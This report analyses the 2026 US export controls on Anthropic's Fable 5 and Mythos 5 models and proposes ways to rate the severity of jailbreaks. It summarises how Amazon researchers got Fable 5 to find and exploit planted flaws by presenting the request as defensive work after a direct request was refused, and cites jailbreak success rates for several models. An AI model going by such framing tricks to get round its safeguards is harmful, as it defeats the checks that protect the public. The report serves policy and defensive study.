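The model with fewer safeguards returned first. The government could check the list of organisations that would use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means technology reaching someone who was not supposed to have it.

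Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick crediting Anthropic with having "worked with the US government to address risks", but the published passages do not identify the risks. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, so the new caution extended beyond Anthropic.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique and made its four commitments to the government. Reuters broke the news and Anthropic confirmed it within hours, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

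### What the Amazon report showed

Outsiders know about the report only from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed it. Both opposed the export controls. Anthropic acknowledges one demonstration exploit in addition to the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified.

Moussouris describes the tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary defence. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

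On 12 June Anthropic described the findings as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". That was incomplete because it left out the demonstration exploit, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. The description also fits the planted flaws poorly, because a model has to find those by analysing the code, whereas it may have read about a catalogued flaw during training. Still, the researchers knew about every flaw in advance. From what Moussouris describes, they did not show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software.

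Anthropic then tested weaker models and says that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration exploit, and lists those three along with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so producing the exploit required little skill.

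This comparison is good evidence that the flaws and the exploit in the report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic ran it itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the result is still plausible because anyone with the report could try to repeat the comparison, and Amazon helped review the evidence.

It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Officials could reasonably worry that the same approach would work on harder code, where Fable 5 might do things that the other models could not. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the capabilities behind the safeguards matter more than the particular flaws in Amazon's report.

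Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its post does not describe a trial on harder code. Such a trial would compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models using the same technique. If CAISI ran one during the June talks, the public has not seen the results.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic in dismissing the report. She wrote that the behaviour "is not a guardrail bypass" and called it the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Her opinion carries weight because she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating to free defensive security work from export controls, so she was unlikely to welcome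 new ones.

Anthropic's own position that this was a bypass is more convincing. The company calls it a minor one that affected only the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. Fable 5 refused a request and the researchers found a way around the refusal, which is a bypass even if what they obtained was harmless.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks wrong, because Anthropic blocked the technique in nearly all cases. The second looks more accurate, because the new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris emphasised this in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

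Over the first weekend, nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives signed an open letter against the controls, Politico reported. They called what Fable 5 had done a "necessary capability" for any model meant to write secure code. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore evidence of how security professionals regard this kind of work in general, but it is little evidence of how strong Amazon's findings are.

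### Where the accounts conflict

| Disputed point | Officials' account | Account from Anthropic's side | What is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When contact began | Talks ran for hours from early Friday, an official told Axios | The government called at about 1 pm | Anthropic gives 5:21 pm for the letter, but no official has published the times of the calls |
| Whether the government gave details | Officials felt that Amazon's findings were "proof" | The deadline came without details, and the evidence was only verbal | The letter gave no reason, as Bloomberg reported |
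| Whether officials offered a joint fix | They begged Anthropic "for hours to work with us" | They never asked, and only set a deadline | Nothing from before the letter; joint work followed it |
| Whether Anthropic refused to pause | Amodei would neither fix the weakness nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | Anthropic disabled the models only after the letter |
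| Whether technical agencies took part | The NSA looked at Amazon's findings | The government had tested the safeguards before launch | Commerce sought no interagency review; CAISI joined the talks on 15 June |

The two accounts of Friday's talks are mostly compatible. More than four hours passed between the 1 pm call and the letter, enough time for three calls and for officials to feel that they had pleaded for hours. Only "early Friday" is hard to reconcile, because the officials who spoke to Cai and Haslett said that they met in the morning and then had trouble reaching Amodei. They may have spoken to other Anthropic staff before that, but nobody has said who.

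Axios, Cai and Haslett, and Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, all attribute the report of a 90-minute deadline to people on Anthropic's side. No official in those articles confirms or denies it. If the 90 minutes began at 1 pm, they ended at about 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. The officials seem to have let the deadline pass while they kept talking. Anthropic had more time than promised, though it could not have known that at 1 pm.

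Anthropic's side also gave slightly inconsistent accounts of the details. A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that the White House gave "no details on the actual threat". The company's statement that night acknowledged verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and described it. Officials may have given no details when they set the deadline, then some on the later calls. By the time it published the statement, Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company could have learned a good deal from Amazon and very little from the government.

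The argument over a joint fix is harder to settle, because the two sides contradict each other and neither has released notes of the calls. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if both the request and the deadline were real, it could only have complied in time by taking the model down and repairing it afterwards. The request could still have been a sincere offer to work together, but Anthropic would have had to shut down its new flagship before seeing written evidence.

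Nobody claims that Amodei agreed to a pause. Cai and Haslett report that he "made no commitments to pull the model", and the models were still running when the letter came. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the weakness. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was "no, we're not going to do anything". The source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, but Anthropic could still have declined to switch the model off. The request for more time and information that Cai and Haslett report could have been a step towards a fix or a way to delay one.

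The claim that the NSA looked at Amazon's findings before the order comes from an anonymous White House official. If Amazon shared its report on Thursday night, as Axios reported, the NSA would have had less than a day to do so. That is enough time to confirm that a technique works, but probably not enough for a careful comparison with other models.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official account on the record. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. His answer does not establish whether CAISI examined Amazon's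 report before 5:21 pm on 12 June or only during the talks that followed. Members of Congress had already asked the department about its authority in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The charges against Anthropic

Officials criticised Anthropic's attitude at least as much as its model. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business on 14 June in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

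Axios and Politico both reported this second complaint in almost the same words. They probably spoke to the same person or received the same statement, so their reports should count as one piece of evidence.

Another official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak Fable 5 and released it anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged this at launch. The company maintains that every developer releases models knowing they can be jailbroken, so the charge matters only if the risk was greater for Fable 5 than for other models. Sacks accused Anthropic, which had built its reputation on safety, of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

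### Suspected Chinese access

The day after the order, a person familiar with the matter said that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish which group this was, how it gained access or how the White House learned of it. Anthropic replied that it bars use of its products from inside China and that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

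Nolan summarised the Semafor report as a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. In the updated article, Albergotti claims only that the group had access to Mythos. The difference matters because use of Amazon's technique would mean that attackers had already discovered the weakness in Fable 5. Repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not help if the group instead got Mythos through one of Anthropic's partners, since the problem would then be with the partner list.

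The suspicion may go back to the South Korean telecommunications company. The White House told Axios it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off a global telecommunications company without any such threat. It is unknown whether Albergotti's source meant this case or a separate one.

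A worry about foreign access would explain two features of the order that Amazon's report does not. The order covered Mythos 5, although the report was about safeguards on Fable 5. It also restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. A simpler explanation for both is that the two products share one underlying model and that the Commerce Department could use export controls within hours. Kessler's phrase about the risks of "dissemination" fits either explanation.

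## How to rate the severity of a reported weakness

Much of the argument on 12 June was about severity. Amodei called the bypass narrow and officials called it a national security threat, but they had no common scale for comparing these judgements. Engineers have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. In early July Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners.

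An agency can conclude little from the existence of a jailbreak alone. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). The proof does not show that anyone can easily find a prompt that gets through, or that the model's answer will be dangerous. Raters have to assess both for each report.

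### Checking the report

A tester starts by repeating the jailbreak. Under the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, a report too vague to reproduce earns no reward. The tester should try the prompt many times, because a model's answers vary. An attacker can readily use a prompt that works 45 times in 50, but one that works once in 50 takes more time, and the 49 failures may alert the developer. The tester should also note the date and the model version, since the developer may retrain a classifier at any time.

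An expert then has to check the answers that the jailbreak produced. If the model lists 40 flaws in a program and only two of them exist, the attacker still has to do most of the work of finding them. The draft scale gives such a jailbreak a lower score.

A report can easily name the wrong model, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, and a screenshot may leave out the notice of the switch. The Resilient Cyber article describes how the classifier switched a conversation to Opus 4.8 while its author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks.

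A well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted what he presented as forbidden answers from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that others contained only public information, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Only Anthropic can check its logs to see whether Fable 5 produced an answer, so anyone reporting a weakness should save the whole conversation and any record of which model replied.

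Anthropic also said that a true jailbreak must both bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something high-risk. This definition is unhelpful because it lets a developer deny that a bypass happened when the developer means that the bypass did little harm. The CJS scale handles this better because a harmless bypass still gets a rating of CJS-0.

Next, the tester gives the same task to weaker models and to ordinary security tools, such as scanners and fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks). For a fair comparison, if Fable 5 had 50 attempts and an expert's help, Haiku 4.5 should get the same. If the tester tells Haiku 4.5 which file contains the flaw, but Fable 5 had to search the whole program, Haiku 4.5 will look more capable than it is.

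Finally, the tester tries the same technique on other tasks. If it made the model find a flaw in a small practice program, the tester checks whether it also makes the model find flaws in a well-defended web browser, write exploits, or spread through a network after a break-in. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works reliably whatever the input prompt. Nobody can try every prompt, so the tester should choose a sample of tasks before starting. Otherwise developers and critics can each pick the tasks that give the result they want.

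### The four classes of request and the safety margin

How much a bypass matters depends on which of Anthropic's four classes of cybersecurity request the safeguard was blocking.

| Class | Why a request belongs there | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
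| High-risk dual use | Professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | It leans towards defence | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
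| Benign | It offers little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Some prohibited activities are close to benign ones. For example, debugging malware is prohibited, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited things, such as testing whether an attack can evade antivirus software, but it prohibits them because they are common in real attacks and could do great harm.

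The risk class for finding vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, finding it is high-risk. Once many widely available models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find and fix it too. The classifiers would then allow work they used to block, even though Fable 5 had not changed.

Suppose a classifier gave every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and the developer was worried about requests above 70. To be safe, the developer could block everything above 40, which would make the requests between 40 and 70 the safety margin. A trick that lowers a request's score from 45 to 35 is a real bypass, because the developer meant to block that request, but the user gets only an answer that was probably harmless. Lowering a score from 95 to 35 is far more serious, because the request is one the developer was worried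 about.

A jailbreak can therefore be real and still unlock very little, so the number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of a model's safety. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for its earlier models, which gave people more harmless requests to "jailbreak". A developer that blocked only ransomware would receive fewer such reports without its model being any safer.

Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison, wrote that the prompts in Amazon's report "worked because they were defensive requests", which would put them in Anthropic's benign or low-risk class. She may be right about those prompts, but the same technique could work on requests from the other two classes, and only testing can show whether it does.

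### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the sum of the scores determines the level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0: no gain over what attackers already have | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
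| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | 0: a single vulnerability | Many different targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on a single prompt or within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0: it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full marks: it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

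Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization is about expertise in prompting AI models. One jailbreak might greatly help an elite hacker but take a prompting specialist weeks to get working. Another might work for anyone who can copy and paste, but produce only what a beginner's tutorial would.

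*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. An example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiple of the risk. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit", and on a logarithmic scale, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities:

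log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If each point meant a doubling, for example, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be eight times as serious.

Capability gain needs a special rule because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds no risk, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is. If the scores were simply added, the other three axes could still give that jailbreak a high total. So when capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A zero for breadth or discoverability doesn't stop the scoring, because a technique that works on only one flaw, or that only a few people know, can still do damage.

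Adding has a drawback, which is that high scores on some axes can make up for low ones on others. A public, effortless trick that gives novices slight help with many tasks could outscore a secret technique that finds one devastating flaw. Anthropic deals with the second case by treating the calculated level as a floor. Raters may raise the level when the formula seems to understate the risk, and the draft gives three examples of when they might:

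- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block it soon.
- It combines with other unfixed weaknesses into something materially worse.

Nobody may lower the level. Anthropic does not explain this rule, but there is a good case for it. The developer has a commercial reason to argue for a lower level, and treating a dangerous jailbreak as minor usually does more harm than treating a minor one as dangerous. The drawback is that some jailbreaks will stay overrated.

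The floor also protects less than it seems to, because a developer that wants a low rating can give low scores on the axes instead of lowering the final level. Capability gain is the obvious axis to score low, since a zero there is enough to make the rating low.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging tool. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text.

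Anthropic rates three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something very valuable, so the ratings are more severe. In the third, set today, the model does the same thing, but every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

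The 2021 versions also show why raters need to be able to raise a level. If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth because Log4Shell is a single vulnerability. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a reason to raise the level.

The capability gain from a jailbreak can drop to zero while the software flaw it exposes is still very dangerous. When Log4Shell became public, attackers rushed to use it on unpatched servers. A jailbroken model that found the flaw a week later would have added almost nothing, because attackers already knew about it. The CJS level measures how much danger the jailbreak adds, so rating the danger of the flaw itself requires a different score.

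### Rating Amazon's finding twice

The two ratings below are illustrations. The first is based on Anthropic's account of its tests, in which weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same exploit. The second is for a hypothetical case in which the technique also works on much harder code and lets Fable 5 do things that only a Mythos-level model can do. No public evidence shows that the technique could do this.

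| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | If it opened a wider route |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Scoring has stopped | High: many kinds of flaw, and exploits for them |
| Ease of weaponization | Scoring has stopped | Middling: ordinary-sounding prompts, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Scoring has stopped | 0 while Amazon keeps the technique confidential |
| Illustrative level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 |

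The CJS-3 rating comes from comparing the imagined version of Amazon's technique with Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak, the public prompt that works across many offensive tasks. The imagined version would be about as broad, but harder to use and not public. A rater could reasonably raise the rating to CJS-4 if the developer had no quick way to block the technique, but Anthropic had a new classifier in less than three weeks.

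The zero for discoverability looks too low. Amazon's researchers found the technique within two days of the launch, and other skilled people might have found it just as quickly. The draft gives a zero if a technique takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but in the second case the low score is justified only until somebody else finds the technique.

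The two ratings are three levels apart, and capability gain accounts for most of the difference. A trial on harder code would have resolved much of that difference.

Officials did not have that result at the time, and they did not need to be sure of the worse case to be worried. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, and a Low jailbreak counts as 1, a High one counts as 25. An official who saw a 10% chance of CJS-3 (High) and a 90% chance of CJS-0 would then calculate an expected risk of 2.5, between Low and Medium. That would justify urgent testing, but not treating the jailbreak as High.

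### Objections to the scale

**Developers would be scoring their own models.** Resilient Cyber expects this conflict of interest to damage the scale's credibility, as it would if software vendors maintained their own scoring system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already contest the severity of what FAR.AI finds. Publishing the criteria helps, because anyone with the evidence can redo the score, but outsiders often lack the evidence, especially the logs and the results from weaker models. It would be better for the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak to score it separately, and for a third party such as CAISI to settle any difference of more than one level.

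**The baseline keeps moving.** If three companies' models can all be jailbroken into writing the same dangerous attack, each company can say its jailbreak adds nothing because an attacker could use either of the other models. All three jailbreaks are then rated CJS-0, and no company hurries to fix its own. As models improve, attackers could become steadily more capable while the scores stay at zero.

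Anthropic could point out that the zero is correct for each company, since one company's fix would not stop the attack. But a fix by all three would stop it, so a government responsible for the whole industry needs a second score. Raters could also measure each jailbreak against the tools that existed on a fixed date, say 1 January 2026, and publish both scores. The existing score would show what one developer's fix would achieve, and the new one would show how much more an attacker can do now than on that date.

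The risk may not grow as fast as the models improve, because defenders get the better tools too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Better tools limit the risk only if defenders patch their systems in time, and many organisations are slow to do so.

Raters also have to decide whether a jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool. In July, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If those two count as existing tools when jailbroken, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity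 scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models. It would be better to count only what a model does without a jailbreak, and to include models that anyone can download, since developers can't withdraw those.

**A narrow finding may be a sign of a broader weakness.** A report describes what one person tried, often in a few days. If the classifier failed on easy code because it misclassified the purpose of the request, it may fail on hard code for the same reason. But almost any jailbreak could be a sign of a broader weakness, and a scale that rated every report by its worst imaginable extension would put them all at CJS-4.

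The draft scale partly allows for this. Breadth has its own axis, and raters may raise the level when several open findings combine. It would help if raters also marked the first rating as provisional and gave it an expiry date. If the developer had not tested the technique on an agreed set of harder tasks by then, the rating would go up by one level. This would give the developer a reason to look for a wider weakness that it would otherwise be better off not finding.

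**A cyber scale may not suit biological weapons.** Anthropic proposes the scale only for cyber jailbreaks. A tester can safely test an exploit by running it on a spare computer, but nobody can safely test a recipe for a pathogen by making it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises. Raters would therefore have to judge capability gain from experts' opinions of the text.

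Breadth is also a weaker guide to severity in biology than in hacking. A hacking technique that works on a thousand targets is much worse than one that works on a single target, but a person who wants to start an epidemic may need only one pathogen, so even a narrow jailbreak could be catastrophic. Patching is also harder in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer than a server update, which an engineer can finish overnight.

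Other groups already measure chemical and biological jailbreaks in different ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice they aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers ban accounts. The rates also leave out how useful the answers were, which capability gain measures.

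*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI weaknesses, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. The tests, some of which cover biological weapons, check whether an answer contains the expected elements, so a long answer full of errors could score well. A biological version of the CJS scale would probably keep capability gain as a criterion, give breadth much less weight and have specialists judge the answers in secret.

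### What software scoring can teach

Anthropic's CJS scale is modeled on CVSS, which the company cites as an example of the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack. The two differ most in how they treat time. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates Base metrics, which cover the qualities of a flaw that stay constant, from Threat metrics, which change over time, and Environmental metrics, which depend on who is using the software. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10 since December 2021, while the CJS rating of a jailbreak that gets a model to find it has dropped to zero.

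A company that still runs the old logging tool needs to know that the flaw is as bad as ever, while a government deciding whether to worry about an AI model needs to know what the model adds. But a CJS level is almost meaningless without a date, and anyone who quotes one should say when the comparison was made and which tools the rater included.

The CJS scale has no equivalent of CVSS's Environmental metrics. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and a jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems are very different events, even if the technique is the same. The gap matters because an agent with access to a hospital's network can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's user still has to carry out the attack. Anthropic cannot know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to assess this themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most will,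 because most organisations never did so for CVSS.

Experience with CVSS also shows the danger of choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this was no better than picking flaws at random. One reason is that attackers never use many of the high-scoring flaws. Security teams now add other measures, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be evidence that people are using the technique, and developers could find some of it in their monitoring.

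Resilient Cyber reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA's *SSVC Calculator* uses decision trees, in which the answers to a series of questions lead to a priority. The questions can differ for people who write patches and people who install them. This approach could also work for jailbreaks, because a developer, an agency and a hospital have different decisions to make about the same finding.

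### Sharing reports and agreeing on one scale

The quality of a severity rating depends on the reports that reach the rater. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has now added a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Even FAR.AI finds that developers set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding.

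A shared scale would make these disagreements easier to settle. If a developer rates a weakness "low" and a researcher rates it "critical", they could compare their ratings on each axis and find that they agree on three but differ on capability gain. They would then know to test capability gain next.

Sharing every report with a central body would improve severity scores. A single developer may not know that a technique also works on four rival models. It also cannot tell when three researchers reporting to three different companies have all found the same technique within a week, which would be strong evidence that attackers could find it too. The central body would have both kinds of information, but it would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that any spy agency would want to steal. It should therefore pass details only to the developers whose models are affected, at least until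 they have a fix.

By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, similar to CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A common system from an industry body would be better than a separate one for each company, but developers would still set the standard for their own products.

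Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with wider membership and suggests OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the most serious web security risks. OWASP is already drafting an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. The author is a founding member of that project, which may explain the preference. Its other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, CISA and Anthropic, so it would at least involve both officials and developers.

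*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would go further and take this job away from companies. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. Because the levels would apply to whole models, officials would still need something like the CJS scale when a company reports a way past one model's safeguards.

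## What an agency may ask for, and what it can compel

Once an agency knows how severe a weakness is, it has to decide what to ask the developer to do. It can ask for as little as a copy of some test results or as much as the withdrawal of the model. On 12 June 2026, US officials went almost directly to the demanding end of that range. When Anthropic did not agree, they used a legal power that nobody had previously used to control access to an AI model.

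### Seven requests, from lightest to heaviest

| Request | Evidence that would justify it | Cost to users and defenders | How quickly it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A credible report of a weakness | Staff time, and some risk of leaks | Nothing to reverse, though a leak is permanent |
| Joint retest | A report detailed enough to repeat | A few days of experts' time | It ends with the test |
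| Targeted fix | A retest that reproduces the weakness and shows some capability gain | More blocked harmless requests | Hours, if the developer keeps the old classifier |
| Closer monitoring | Signs that people are using the technique, or a fix that will take weeks | Less privacy | At once, but the stored data remain until someone deletes them |
| Access limited to vetted users | Substantial help to attackers and no quick fix | Everyone else loses the model, including small security teams | Days or weeks, a group of users at a time |
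| Temporary pause | A real chance of serious harm within days, which lighter steps would not prevent | Everyone loses the model, including defenders halfway through a repair | Hours, once both sides agree that the condition for ending it has been met |
| Withdrawal | Repeated failure to bring a serious risk down | Customers must rebuild their work on another model | Slowly, since many customers will not come back |

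The order is approximate. Closer monitoring can bother customers more than a fix does, because the developer's staff may read their conversations.

An agency can make several of these requests at once. Suppose it receives a report like Amazon's on a Thursday night. On Friday morning it could ask the developer to search its logs for anyone else using the technique, and start a joint retest on both easy and hard code. If the results on hard code looked bad by the evening, the developer could limit the model to vetted users over the weekend while its engineers worked on the classifier.

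A developer can also apply a crude fix while it works on a precise one. Fable 5's classifiers already pass blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could in principle have sent everything that looked like security work to that model for a few days. People using Fable 5 to draft reports would not have noticed. But Amazon's prompts looked like ordinary work on code, so the block might have had to cover a lot of programming too.

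Limited access is the easiest of the heavy measures to undo in stages. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations on 26 June, he also cleared Anthropic's own foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. They had been without a licence for two weeks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

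Unlike a withdrawal, a pause comes with a condition for ending it, though the two look the same to customers on the first day. Lutnick's letter of 12 June required licences "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so as written it was closer to a withdrawal.

### What defenders lose

Heavy requests are especially harmful in cybersecurity because they can take the model away from people who protect everyone else. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) quotes an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross in which security experts wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". They argued that coders and security teams need AI to fix flaws in new and decades-old code before adversaries find them. William Wright, the head of Closed Door Security,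 did not sign the letter but also opposed the ban, telling Infosecurity Magazine that such an abrupt cut-off would cause huge logistical problems for Anthropic's partners in critical industries.

The letter contains a tension. The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could find insecure code just as well as Fable 5. If so, defenders could switch to one of those and lose little. If Fable 5 was much better, defenders lost a lot, but a jailbreak would also have given attackers more.

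Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who signed the letter, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and get back all its security bugs. Only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration exploit into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If he is right, the greatest loss to defenders was Mythos 5, which only vetted partners had.

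The loss was probably large. Before the shutdown, Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high and critical vulnerabilities in important software, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards, so unless the suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos was well founded, the part of the order that caused the greatest loss had the least evidence behind it.

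### What makes a request reasonable

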